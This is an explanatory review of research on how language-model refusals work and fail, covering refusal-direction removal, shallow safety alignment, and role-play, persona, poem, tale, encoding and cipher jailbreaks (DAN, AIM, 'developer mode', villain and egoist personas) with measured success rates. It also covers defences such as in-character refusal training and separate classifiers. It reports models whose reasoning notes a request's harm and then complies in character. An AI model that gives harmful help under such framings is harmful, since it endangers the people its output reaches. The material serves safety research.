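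The method uses harmful requests but no harmful answers, so the altered models had already learned whatever dangerous content they produced. This is more direct evidence of retained knowledge than the counting and toxicity experiments offer. The models also kept other abilities. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics changed by 1.5 points or less. Scores on a test of truthfulness fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because its questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse.

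However, an altered model can give only information it has learned. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, Gemma 7B with its refusal direction removed listed baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salts, which is roughly a recipe for a bath bomb. An automatic safety check correctly rated the answer harmless, but it would have counted as a successful attack if the only measure were whether the model refused.

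The researchers describe their work as an existence proof. They are unsure what the direction represents, and suggest it could be "harm" or "danger" as easily as refusal. They also caution that the result may not hold for larger or proprietary models.

### Several directions with much the same effect

Later work has complicated the idea of a single refusal direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three chat models. Some kinds involved safety, such as refusing hate speech or help with crimes. Others were responses to requests that a model can't fulfil, requests with missing information, and questions that treat the model as if it had a body.

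The cosine similarity between directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was typically 0.4 to 0.6 in Gemma 2, though several pairs were close to 0. Two random directions in a space this large would almost always score near 0, so the directions in Gemma 2 are different but mostly related. The safety directions resembled each other more than they resembled the rest.

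Adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect. The models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the two rates rose together. The choice of direction mainly changed how the models worded their refusals, which ranged from stating a policy to asking for more information. Joad and colleagues also broke the activations down into features and found a core set that many kinds of refusal share, along with many specialised features for particular kinds.

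When the researchers removed the safety direction, safety refusals fell sharply, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of requests in the groups unrelated to safety. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 groups reduced refusals across a much wider range of requests.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, reports that Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion by another method. They found cones of directions, in which any positive mixture of a few basic directions can also control refusal. Together these results weaken the claim that refusal has a single internal cause, but one well-chosen direction was still enough to suppress most safety refusals in all three of Joad and colleagues' models.

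### Harm and refusal as separate signals

If the refusal direction represented harmfulness, a model without it would treat a dangerous request as harmless. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

A chat program places a few fixed marker tokens between the user's request and the model's answer. When Zhao and colleagues left them out, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 100% to 85% for Llama 2, from 96% to 59% for Llama 3 and from 98% to 81% for Qwen2. The requests were unchanged, so much of the refusal behavior seemed to form only after the model had read the markers.

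The team then compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last marker. For an activation $h$, they calculated

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

where each $\mu$ is the average activation for requests of that kind. A positive score means that $h$ is closer to the harmful requests that the model refused. The informative cases are the model's mistakes, namely harmful requests that it accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the request, accepted harmful requests still scored as harmful. At the last marker, they scored like the harmless requests that the model had accepted. Wrongly refused harmless requests showed the reverse pattern. The models had registered harm at one point and settled on a refusal at another.

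Such clusters show only correlation, so Zhao and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the two signals should lead to opposite answers. They asked the model whether harmless requests, such as how to "kill" the lights in a room, could cause harm. The model normally answers no. Adding the harm direction changed the answer to yes, while adding the refusal direction still produced a no. This is consistent with the refusal direction triggering the language of refusal without changing the model's assessment of harm.

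Some jailbreaks also weakened the refusal signal while leaving most of the harm signal in place, and role-play may work in a similar way. Fine-tuning the models to accept harmful requests barely changed the harm signal either, which agrees with the finding in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* about code-writing models. A detector that reads this surviving signal worked at least as well across several jailbreaks as Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to flag unsafe content.

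### The first few tokens of an answer

Qi and colleagues (2024) found that safety fine-tuning mainly changes a model's predictions for the first few tokens of an answer. They call this shallow safety alignment.

A standard way to measure such a change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. For a request $x$ and the first tokens of an answer $y$, the divergence at position $k$ is

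$$D_k = \sum_v p_{\text{tuned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary and $y_{<k}$ stands for the answer so far. If the two models agree completely, $D_k$ is zero. Suppose that a base model opens with a refusal 10% of the time and the tuned model 98% of the time. Counting only those two outcomes, the divergence is about 2.2. If the models later differ only slightly over some word, with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.55, the divergence there is about 0.005. In a shallow model, $D_k$ is large for the first few values of $k$ and small after that.

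If a model's answer begins without a refusal, the rest is much like what the base model would have written. An attack, or further training that weakens refusals, therefore has to change only the first few tokens.

The refusal-direction researchers estimated each model's chance of refusing from the first token of its response alone, because each model family opens its refusals with only one or two stock phrases. This shows that the first token indicates whether a refusal is coming, but it doesn't show that safety fine-tuning leaves later predictions unchanged.

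Qi and colleagues proposed extending safety training beyond the opening tokens of an answer. One method adds examples in which an answer begins with harmful text and then turns into a refusal, so that the model learns to stop partway through. They also proposed penalties that limit changes to the model's opening tokens during later fine-tuning.

### Why models forget to refuse

Shallow alignment explains where refusals are weak, but not why harmless further training can erase them. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) attribute the erasure to the refusals themselves in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*. Developers often train a model to give nearly the same short apology to thousands of different requests, and Zhang and colleagues argue that the model learns this as an isolated habit with few connections to the rest of its language.

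In one study, Llama 3 8B began half of its answers to 1,000 harmful requests with the same few words, while the most common opening for 1,000 harmless requests appeared in about 1% of answers. Models were then trained on three kinds of answer to harmful requests: a fixed refusal, a fixed sentence unrelated to the request, and a natural explanation of why the particular request was harmful. The models learned the fixed refusal and the unrelated sentence equally fast, within about 100 steps. The natural explanations never became a fixed formula.

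The gradient, which gives the size and direction of the change that training would make, also differed. On the same four harmful requests, its magnitude was 58.6 for the fixed refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary fixed string and 7.3 for natural answers. Training would therefore change the model much more to teach it a stock apology than to teach it an explanation in its own style. Four requests are a very small sample, and Zhang and colleagues note that the comparison doesn't separate the effect of natural wording from that of length or relevance.

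In the main test, the team trained three base models on 9,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe answers, then on 10,000 more ordinary examples. The table gives the share of harmful requests each model answered harmfully before and after the second stage. The "deep" rows show models given the kind of training Qi and colleagues proposed, in which the refusal comes after some unsafe text.

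| Safe answers used in training | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusals | 49% → 75% | 24% → 87% | 42% → 80% |
| Fixed refusals, deep | 65% → 76% | 16% → 85% | 77% → 82% |
| Natural answers | 29% → 59% | 11% → 70% | 35% → 61% |
| Natural answers, deep | 37% → 69% | 15% → 74% | 64% → 79% |

Models trained on natural answers ended up safest in every case, but they still lost much of their safety. On Qwen2.5, their harmful rate rose by 30 points, compared with 26 for models trained on fixed refusals, so they ended up safer only because they started with a lower harmful rate. Mistral's harmful rate rose by about 60 points with either kind of training. Only Llama 3 clearly lost safety more slowly when trained on natural answers.

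The deep examples barely improved the final rates and often made the models less safe from the start. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the unsafe text in the examples, which a model can learn to reproduce. This is a weak test of Qi and colleagues' proposal, because these base models had seen only 1,000 harmful requests, and commercial chat models get far more safety training.

Preference training worked better at first, but the result after the same ordinary training was similar. The harmful rate of another Mistral model, which already followed instructions, fell close to zero with preference training, then rose to 75% after the ordinary training, or 71% with natural answers.

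Zhang and colleagues also measured how unusual a model's safe answers were, using perplexity, the inverse of the average probability (a geometric mean) that the original model gave each token. After Llama 3 was trained on fixed refusals, its safe answers had a perplexity of 38, or a probability of about 0.026 per token. After training on natural answers, the perplexity was 3.6, or about 0.28 per token. Higher perplexity went with more forgetting, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.67 within each pairing of model and dataset but only 0.28 across all the experiments. The researchers call perplexity a screening tool and do not claim that it causes the forgetting.

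Other work supports parts of the theory. Shairah and colleagues (2025) trained models to justify a refusal at length, and Zhang and colleagues report that such models better withstood suppression of the refusal direction. Li and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation based on location. They identified a few adjacent layers that are mainly responsible for distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, and found that models kept much more of their safety when those layers were frozen during later training. The two explanations are compatible, but no experiment described here tests them against each other.

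The measured effect of safety training also depends on how answers are judged. For Llama 3, Zhang and colleagues compared a model with no safety training to the safety-trained versions before any further training. Llama Guard, a classifier for unsafe content, flagged 93% of answers from the model without safety training, 45% after training on fixed refusals and 36% after training on natural answers. A stricter measure, which counted only answers with usable harmful detail, gave 28%, 24% and 21%. On the scale that Souly and colleagues devised, where higher is worse, the model trained on fixed refusals scored 0.290, slightly above the 0.261 of the model without safety training. Safety training greatly reduced the number of answers that looked unsafe but removed little of the usable harmful help.

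## How fictional framing and persona prompts get past refusals

ChatGPT's users found role-play jailbreaks before researchers studied them. In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, they began sharing prompts that told the model to play DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a character with no rules. Other users asked for forbidden instructions as a scene in a novel, or as a bedtime story told by a late grandmother.

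Shen and colleagues (2023) collected jailbreak prompts that people had posted online and sorted them into types. Deshpande and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT produced more toxic text when told to speak as particular characters. Shah and colleagues (2023) had a language model write the persona prompts, choosing characters likely to carry out harmful instructions. Later researchers automated the search further. *Disentangling Intent from Role* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a genetic algorithm that varies and recombines persona descriptions, keeping the most successful ones. It substantially lowered the refusal rates of models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

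Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, measured how well the early prompts worked. They took 32 harmful requests from the developers' safety tests, tried them on three models with 30 prompting methods, and labelled the answers by hand. Four of the methods were role-play prompts from a website where users voted for their favourite jailbreaks. The table gives the share of requests that got an on-topic answer, whatever its quality.

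| Prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| A character called AIM | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| A fictional "developer mode" | 78% | 53% | 0% |
| "Developer mode" that opens with a rant | 97% | 50% | 9% |
| An evil confidant, in the standing instructions | 88% | 53% | not tested |

The evil confidant prompt never worked on GPT-4 when the user sent the same text, so where a persona prompt appears can matter as much as its content. On a larger set of 317 requests, AIM got GPT-4 to answer 86% and Claude to answer none.

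Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, but so broadly that it also refused a harmless request with the same role-play framing. The training didn't protect Claude against other methods, and at least one of the attacks worked for each of the 32 requests.

A year later, models were still easy to jailbreak. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* (2024) describes tests of four models by the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Basic jailbreaks got harmful answers in 90–100% of cases when the researchers made five attempts. If one success in five was enough and the attempts were independent, a success rate of about 37% per attempt would produce the 90% figure.

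### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for these failures. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these goals conflict.

Researchers told models to begin every answer with a cheerful, compliant phrase. The instruction is harmless, so a model trained to follow instructions will follow it. Refusals rarely come after such an opening in pretraining text, so the most likely continuation is an answer. This worked on 22% of requests with GPT-4, compared with 6% when the required opening was only "Hello!". Another prompt, which banned the usual words of a refusal, worked on 25% of requests, and on none when the researchers reversed its rules.

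Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training objective. In the method that Ouyang and colleagues used for GPT-3, reinforcement learning raises the reward, while a penalty keeps the model close to the one it started from. Another term, left out here, rewards continued text prediction. For a prompt $x$, a starting model $\pi_0$ and a trained model $\pi$, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x, y)] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

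where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The model that maximises this has, for a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $s$, the odds

$$\frac{\pi(h \mid x)}{\pi(s \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_0(h \mid x)}{\pi_0(s \mid x)} \, e^{-(r(x, s) - r(x, h))/\beta}$$

As an invented example, suppose that the starting model is equally likely to give a harmful answer and to refuse, and that the reward is $5\beta$ higher for refusing. The trained model then gives the harmful answer about 0.7% of the time. If a persona prompt multiplies the starting model's odds of answering by 1,000 and the reward gap stays the same, the rate rises to 87%. Training can cancel this increase only if the reward gap on persona prompts is about $12\beta$. Real training stops short of the maximum, but under the formula, a strong enough context can make a harmful answer likely even when the reward correctly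 favours refusal.

The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety fine-tuning, so a model can understand kinds of prompts that it never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues encoded harmful requests in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. GPT-4 was capable enough to read the encoding and answered 34% of the requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a less capable model, mostly failed to understand them, so its answers were unclear in 91% of cases and harmful in 3%.

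Wei and colleagues classify DAN as a competing-objectives jailbreak. Its long list of character instructions draws on the model's training to follow instructions, and its demand that each answer start with the character's name draws on text prediction. Rules against warnings and apologies work like the ban on refusal words. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) also classifies DAN and automated persona prompts as competing-objectives jailbreaks.

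A fictional setting can also exploit mismatched generalisation. A model that has learned to refuse mostly plain questions may not refuse the same request when it is part of a screenplay. In the test closest to this, Wei and colleagues asked for the harmful content as an encyclopaedia article, which worked on 38% of requests with GPT-4 and none with Claude.

A successful story is not enough to tell which explanation is right, because it may both encourage the model to comply and be unlike the examples in the safety training. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the commercial models and describe their evidence as indirect. Peláez-González and colleagues add a third weakness, a lack of robustness. Where safety training had too few examples, small changes of wording can turn a refusal into an answer.

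### Heroes, egoists and villains

In the odds formula, a persona can also make a harmful answer less likely if the character would plausibly refuse. Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowing-but-Doing* with 80 fictional characters from an existing dataset, 20 at each of four moral levels: moral paragons such as Superman, flawed but good characters such as Sherlock Holmes, egoists such as Han Solo, and villains such as Voldemort.

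The harmful tasks came from a set of 60 that already used persuasion, for example by appealing to logic or authority. A program matched each character with the five tasks that suited it best, which gave 400 cases. People checked that each pairing made sense. Another model then rewrote each task as a scene involving the character, without changing its harmful goal. GPT-4o mini judged the answers, and its judgments closely matched human labels on a sample of 200.

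The table compares the original tasks, without a persona, with the rewritten scenes. Doubao 1.5 Pro Character and CoSER-8B are models tuned for role-play.

| Model | No persona | Moral paragons | Flawed but good | Egoists | Villains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 21% | 33% | 85% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46% | 16% | 27% | 78% | 84% |
| Qwen3-32B | 58% | 16% | 27% | 84% | 86% |
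| Qwen3-8B | 49% | 14% | 27% | 71% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56% | 19% | 35% | 76% | 57% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro Character | 62% | 25% | 36% | 63% | 77% |
| CoSER-8B | 4% | 12% | 17% | 40% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 11% | 8% | 3% | 15% | 4% |

Seven of the eight models were safer when playing a hero than with no persona. The jailbreak success rate against Qwen3-32B was 58% with no persona, 16% when it played heroes, and 86% when it played villains. Earlier studies had found that kind personas gave little protection, so the detailed scenes in this test may have helped.

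In every model, the largest rise between neighbouring levels came between the flawed but good characters and the egoists. It was 57 points for Qwen3-32B, 43 for Qwen3-8B and 12 for GPT-OSS-20B. A character who breaks rules for personal gain, without being cruel, is often enough to get past a refusal. Llama even gave harmful answers more often as an egoist than as a villain. A filter that detected only villainous personas would therefore miss many role-play jailbreaks.

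Qin and colleagues also measured the effect of the persona without the rewritten scene. For Qwen3-32B, a villain's persona alone raised the rate from 58% to 90%, and adding the scene lowered it slightly. DeepSeek's rate rose from 46% to 75% with the persona, and to 84% when the scene was added. For CoSER-8B, the rate for villains was only 3% without the scene and 40% with it. Whether the persona or the scene has the larger effect therefore depends on the model.

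Different characters had different tasks, so some levels might have had easier ones. Qin and colleagues checked this on Qwen3-32B. Without a persona, the paragons' tasks and the villains' tasks both succeeded 60% of the time. The team then swapped the two sets. Paragons complied with 27% of their own tasks and 18% of the villains' tasks, while villains complied with 59% of either set. Paragons still complied less than villains, but the villains' 59% is no higher than the rate without a persona. The swap therefore supports the claim that paragons lower compliance better than the claim that villains raise it.

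### Reasoning that notes the risk

Four of the models write out their reasoning before they answer. Qin and colleagues had a judge read each reasoning trace and record whether the model identified the request as harmful. The judge also looked for eight kinds of excuse, adapted from the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of how people justify harmful acts to themselves. The most common excuse was that the model had to comply to stay true to its character. The table covers the villain scenes.

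| Model | Trace notes the risk | Trace says the role requires it | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64% | 90% | 84% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66% | 92% | 86% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54% | 94% | 74% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93% | 17% | 4% |

The excuse that the scene was only fiction was rare, averaging 4.5%. This is surprising, because the fictional setting is the most obvious feature of these prompts.

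Qin and colleagues use the phrase "knowing but doing" for cases in which the model identifies the harm in its trace and complies anyway. The rates in the table give a lower limit on how common these cases were. Qwen3-32B noted the risk in 66% of cases and answered in 86%, so it did both in at least 52%. At least 60% of its harmful answers therefore followed a trace that noted the risk. The same calculation gives lower limits of 57% for DeepSeek and 38% for Qwen3-8B.

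According to the study's introduction, 92% of successful villain jailbreaks contained the excuse about staying in character. That figure matches Qwen3-32B's rate over all villain cases, including the unsuccessful ones. The average for the four models was 73%, lowered by GPT-OSS-20B, which usually dropped the character and refused.

The model writes its trace under the influence of the same persona prompt, and the trace may not reflect what caused the answer. Qin and colleagues treat traces as a proxy and make no claim about real psychological states. To test the proxy, they gave a judge only the traces, and it correctly predicted whether the model had complied in 93.5% of cases. This evidence is limited because reasoning often ends by stating what the model will do, so the judge could succeed even if the excuses had no effect on the decision. Llama 3.1 70B wrote no trace, and its rate still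 rose by 41 points from the flawed but good characters to the egoists. Measuring a model's internal activity can test the explanation more directly.

### Poems and tales

A request's literary form can also get it past refusals, even when the prompt doesn't give the model a character. In 2023, Wei and colleagues tested a method based on poems that worked on only 12% of requests with GPT-4 and Claude. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) report in *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* that harmful requests written as poems succeeded 62% of the time on average across 25 models. When they embedded requests in short tales and asked for an analysis of the story, the average success rate across 26 models was 71.3%, with a single message per attempt.

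The rates varied by developer, from 47.5% for Anthropic's models to about 91% for the Qwen and Llama families. OpenAI's smaller models had resisted the poems, with rates of 10% or less, but rates for the company's models ranged from 35% to 57% with the tales. Larger models had generally been more vulnerable to the poems, but size made little difference with the tales.

Success rates also varied by subject. They were 95% for requests about manipulating people, 90% for cyberattacks, and 51.5% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that developers train models hardest to refuse weapons requests, and that manipulation fits more easily into a story.

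The 71.3% average may cover only the ten best-performing prompts rather than all 40, because the breakdown by subject is labelled as covering those ten and gives the same overall figure. The tales also already contained some of the harmful material, which the models restated and expanded. A success therefore shows that the model failed to refuse, but not that the dangerous details came from pretraining.

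When models did refuse, they rarely pointed out the harmful content in the tale. They declined the analysis in general terms or gave very short answers. Bisconti and colleagues take this as a sign that the refusals came from general caution rather than from recognising the hidden request.

### Refusing in character

Qin and colleagues tried to train a model to resist role-play jailbreaks without spoiling harmless role-play. Their method, MD-Shield, teaches the model to reject the excuse that its role requires it to comply. GPT-4 rewrote 180 successful jailbreaks as examples of good behaviour. In each one, the model considers whether the request would cause real harm, then refuses in the character's own voice. A thief might refuse out of professional pride, and a character asked to write a defamatory letter proposes confronting the person with evidence instead. Requests that are dangerous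 only within the story, such as one for a magic spell, get a normal answer.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on these examples, mixed with harmless role-play. The table compares the resulting model with the original and with two other models trained for safer reasoning.

| Test | Qwen3-8B | MD-Shield | RealSafe-R1 | STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cases, familiar characters | 25.8% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 10.9% |
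| New characters | 7.8% | 4.4% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Persuasion | 40.7% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| Jailbreaks collected online | 14.2% | 4.8% | 1.6% | 9.8% |
| Other role-play requests | 6.6% | 2.3% | 5.2% | 2.7% |

RealSafe-R1 had lower attack success rates than MD-Shield on four of these five tests, but MD-Shield was better at staying in character. On the last test, it scored 0.91 out of 1 for playing its role faithfully, compared with 0.70 for RealSafe-R1 and 0.43 for STAR-1, which tended to fall back on a generic refusal. That difference may matter to the company behind a role-play app but not to a developer of a general assistant.

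The result for new characters is less convincing than the others, because the original model already refused most of those requests. All the tests used single exchanges, so they don't show whether the training would still work in a long conversation where the user gradually builds a character.

### Making refusals independent of the persona

Li and colleagues start from the principle that a model's decision about a harmful request shouldn't depend on the character it is playing. For any persona $p$ and harmful request $q$, the chance of a safe answer should be about the same with or without the persona:

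$$\pi(y_{\text{safe}} \mid p, q) \approx \pi(y_{\text{safe}} \mid q)$$

The persona may still change the style of the answer. To enforce the principle, they add a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p, q}\big[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid q) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid p, q)\big) \big]$$

Training penalizes the model when its answers in character differ from its answers without a persona, which serve as the teacher. Suppose a model refuses 98% of the time when asked plainly but only 14% of the time in character. If every answer is classed as either a refusal or a harmful answer, the penalty is about 1.8, and it falls to zero when the two rates are equal. The training procedure holds the teacher's answers fixed during each update. Otherwise the model could lower the penalty by making its plain answers as harmful as its answers in character.

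The model does not learn which answers are safe by copying the teacher, so Li and colleagues add preference training that favours safe answers. They also add ordinary examples to keep the model from refusing too much. In each round of training, a program searches for personas that jailbreak the current model, and the model then trains on the results. Li and colleagues report that the strongest personas succeeded much less often against Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with little loss of general ability.

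The principle has a drawback when the teacher is unreliable. In tests by Qin and colleagues, Qwen3-32B answered 58% of the harmful tasks without a persona and 16% when playing a moral paragon. Making the model's answers exactly independent of the persona would remove this benefit along with the harm from villain personas. The preference training could make up for this by improving the answers the model gives without a persona, but the penalty alone could not.

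### Training one safe character

Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, took the opposite approach and trained models to have a good persona. A language model first wrote a description of an honest, kind and capable character. It then answered, as that character, about 600 questions from personality and values questionnaires, many of them rewritten as everyday situations. The researchers added 240 harmful requests, each with a refusal in the character's voice, and fine-tuned models on the answers without showing them the description.

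The choice of questionnaires follows from Bayes' rule, which also updates the characters' weights in the mixture account. Answers about making friends or obeying the law are better evidence of which character the model should become than answers to factual questions, which are much the same whoever gives them.

The comparison models trained on the same 240 harmful requests, but with ordinary refusals and conversations instead of the questionnaires. The table gives average attack success rates. In the last two columns, the researchers forced each answer to begin with a compliant phrase to test whether safety depends on the first few tokens. Those two columns are averages over three sets of requests, and the others are averages over five.

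| Model | Before training | Ordinary refusals | Safe character | Ordinary refusals, forced opening | Safe character, forced opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base | 73.6% | 7.7% | 1.8% | 65.1% | 23.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 65.8% | 15.3% | 8.7% | 42.6% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, base | 55.6% | 14.1% | 14.4% | 41.3% | 19.6% |
| LRC-4B, base | 37.2% | 22.2% | 18.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, chat | 24.1% | 20.6% | 21.9% | 17.2% | 28.6% |
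| Qwen3 4B, chat | 7.5% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 6.7% | 1.9% |

Safe-character training helped three of the four base models, and all four when the answer had a forced opening. This fits the idea that a persona influences the whole answer, while a stock refusal mainly influences its start. The two chat models gained less, and both were more vulnerable after safe-character training than after ordinary refusal training, except that Qwen3 did better with the forced opening. Pang and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the chat models' earlier training, which left less room for improvement.

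These are small models, and the scoring counted an empty answer as a refusal. The results give a company little reason to switch methods if its chat model already has a firm assistant persona. The more interesting suggestion is that a safe persona can generalise beyond the harmful requests in its training. On an unfamiliar set of harmful requests, 16.7% succeeded against Gemma after ordinary refusal training, compared with 2.3% with the safe character.

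### Classifiers outside the model

The developer of a closed model can also add separate classifiers that read requests and answers and block harmful ones. Anthropic did this with its Constitutional Classifiers, published in 2025. To build them, the company writes a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, has a language model generate examples of each, and trains the classifiers on those examples. A 2026 successor judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it.

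Role-play is poorly suited to getting past a separate classifier that checks the model's answers. A persona prompt can change how the main model behaves, but the classifier doesn't adopt the persona, and any dangerous instructions in the answer are still in plain words. Codes are a bigger problem. Wei and colleagues warned in 2023 that a filter less capable than the model would miss text that only the model could decode.

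The attacks that experts now use fit this reasoning. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) describes 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who attacked deployed safeguards. Nineteen hide the request and the answer in a cipher. The other nine use techniques such as role-play and instructions planted in the input, and some jailbreaks combine several strategies. The researchers chose the 28 for variety, so the proportions do not show how often attackers use each technique.

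The UK's AI Security Institute measures progress by how long its experts take to break a model. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found a 40-fold difference in the effort needed to break two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. The time needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many requests, rose from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The institute still found some weakness in every system it tested.

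The improvement does not extend to every subject. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies said his team needed about five hours to get answers about biological misuse from a model, but only about ten minutes to get answers on other harmful subjects from the same model. He credits the progress to companies' investment in defences such as separate classifiers, not to more capable models. People do not always have to do the extra work themselves, because in February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

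### Role-play against recent frontier models

The simplest role-play prompts now rarely work on some of the strongest models. In a 2026 explainer by the German public broadcaster Deutschlandfunk, the technology journalist Eva Wolfangel says that claiming to be writing a novel hardly ever works anymore, although every chatbot has been jailbroken.

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, reports jailbreak results for three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The study used 7,826 harmful requests and counted an answer as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated it harmful. One family of attacks used six fixed templates, including a DAN-style character and an encyclopaedia article. Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers to 0.17% of these attempts and Fable 5 to 0.04%. Even if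 every success came from the DAN template, its success rate would be only 1.0% on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5. Franco did not run the templates on Fable 5.1.

Prompts written for the particular request worked better. In another family of attacks, an attacker model rewrote each request once, using human persuasion strategies that include role-play, appeals to authority and hypothetical cases. The success rate was 3.0% on Opus 4.8, 0.4% on Fable 5 and 7.6% on Fable 5.1. When the attacker could try many versions and learn from the answers, the rates rose to 8.5%, 5.0% and 8.8%. A single rewrite was therefore almost as effective against Fable 5.1 as repeated attempts, and Fable 5.1 had the highest rate in both tests although it was the newest of the three models.

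The study used a different attacker model for Fable 5.1, which may explain some of the difference. The study's persuasion rates combine role-play with the other persuasion strategies. The averages also hide large differences between subjects. For example, the persuasive rewrites succeeded on 45.6% of requests to Fable 5.1 about psychological manipulation.

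## What changes inside a model when it takes on a role

Models that comply with a harmful request while playing a role often write in their reasoning that the request is harmful, but this reasoning may not show what caused the answer. Researchers who read and edit models' activations have proposed two accounts of what a role changes. In the harm-signal account, the model detects that a request is harmful, but the signal is weak by the time the answer begins. In the drift account, the model moves away from its Assistant persona and becomes more likely to do what other characters would do.

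### Harmful requests and their harmless counterparts

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, by Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), tests the harm-signal account. The researchers took 920 harmful requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. For each one they wrote a harmless counterpart with the same topic, grammatical form and requested output, so any difference in a model's internal states between the two should mostly reflect the harm rather than the topic.

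They then put every request into four wrappers, templates that add a persona, a scenario and closing instructions. The wrappers presented the request as part of an academic threat analysis, a military briefing, a security exercise or a historical case study. Without a wrapper, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the harmful requests, depending on the model and the collection. Averaged over the four wrappers, they refused between 0% and 10.4%. Qwen3 went from refusing nearly every AdvBench request to refusing none.

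### Measuring the signal at two places

Chowdhury and colleagues computed a contrast between harmful and harmless requests in much the same way as the refusal direction, once for plain requests, $r$, and once for wrapped requests, $\delta$. They then measured how much of the plain contrast survives in the wrapper:

$$\rho = \frac{\langle \delta, r \rangle}{\|r\|^2} = \frac{\|\delta\|}{\|r\|} \cos(\delta, r)$$

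A score near 1 means the wrapped contrast is about as strong as the plain one in the same direction, and a score near 0 means the wrapped contrast has almost no strength in that direction. The researchers calculated the score over the words of the request and again over the marker tokens that introduce the model's answer.

They considered only requests that a model refused when asked plainly, and split them by whether the wrapper reversed the refusal. The table gives the range across three models of values averaged over the last quarter of each model's layers.

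| Collection | Outcome in the wrapper | Score at the request | Score at the start of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Refusal reversed | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
| AdvBench | Refusal held | 0.74–0.83 | 0.26–0.30 |
| HarmBench | Refusal reversed | 0.79–0.85 | 0.17–0.25 |
| HarmBench | Refusal held | 0.76–0.85 | 0.35–0.40 |

The score at the request is high in every row and doesn't predict whether the refusal holds. On AdvBench, the score at the start of the answer is two to three times higher when the refusal holds than when it fails. Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern safety-relay attenuation. Qwen3 is missing from the table because none of its refusals held. Its AdvBench score at the start of the answer was even lower, at 0.07.

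For Llama on AdvBench, the contrast at the request kept 99% of its length and had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with the plain contrast, for a score of 0.80. At the start of the answer, it kept 29% of its length and had a cosine similarity of 0.47, for a score of 0.14. The shrinking separates the two outcomes more reliably than the change of direction. In all 20 combinations of model, collection and wrapper that the researchers could compare, the contrast shrank more when the refusal was reversed, but it turned further in only 13.

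Some of the comparison groups are tiny, because under two of the wrappers Llama still refused only four or five of the 457 AdvBench requests. The researchers repeated the analysis without the smallest groups and with one shared reference direction, and the gap remained each time.

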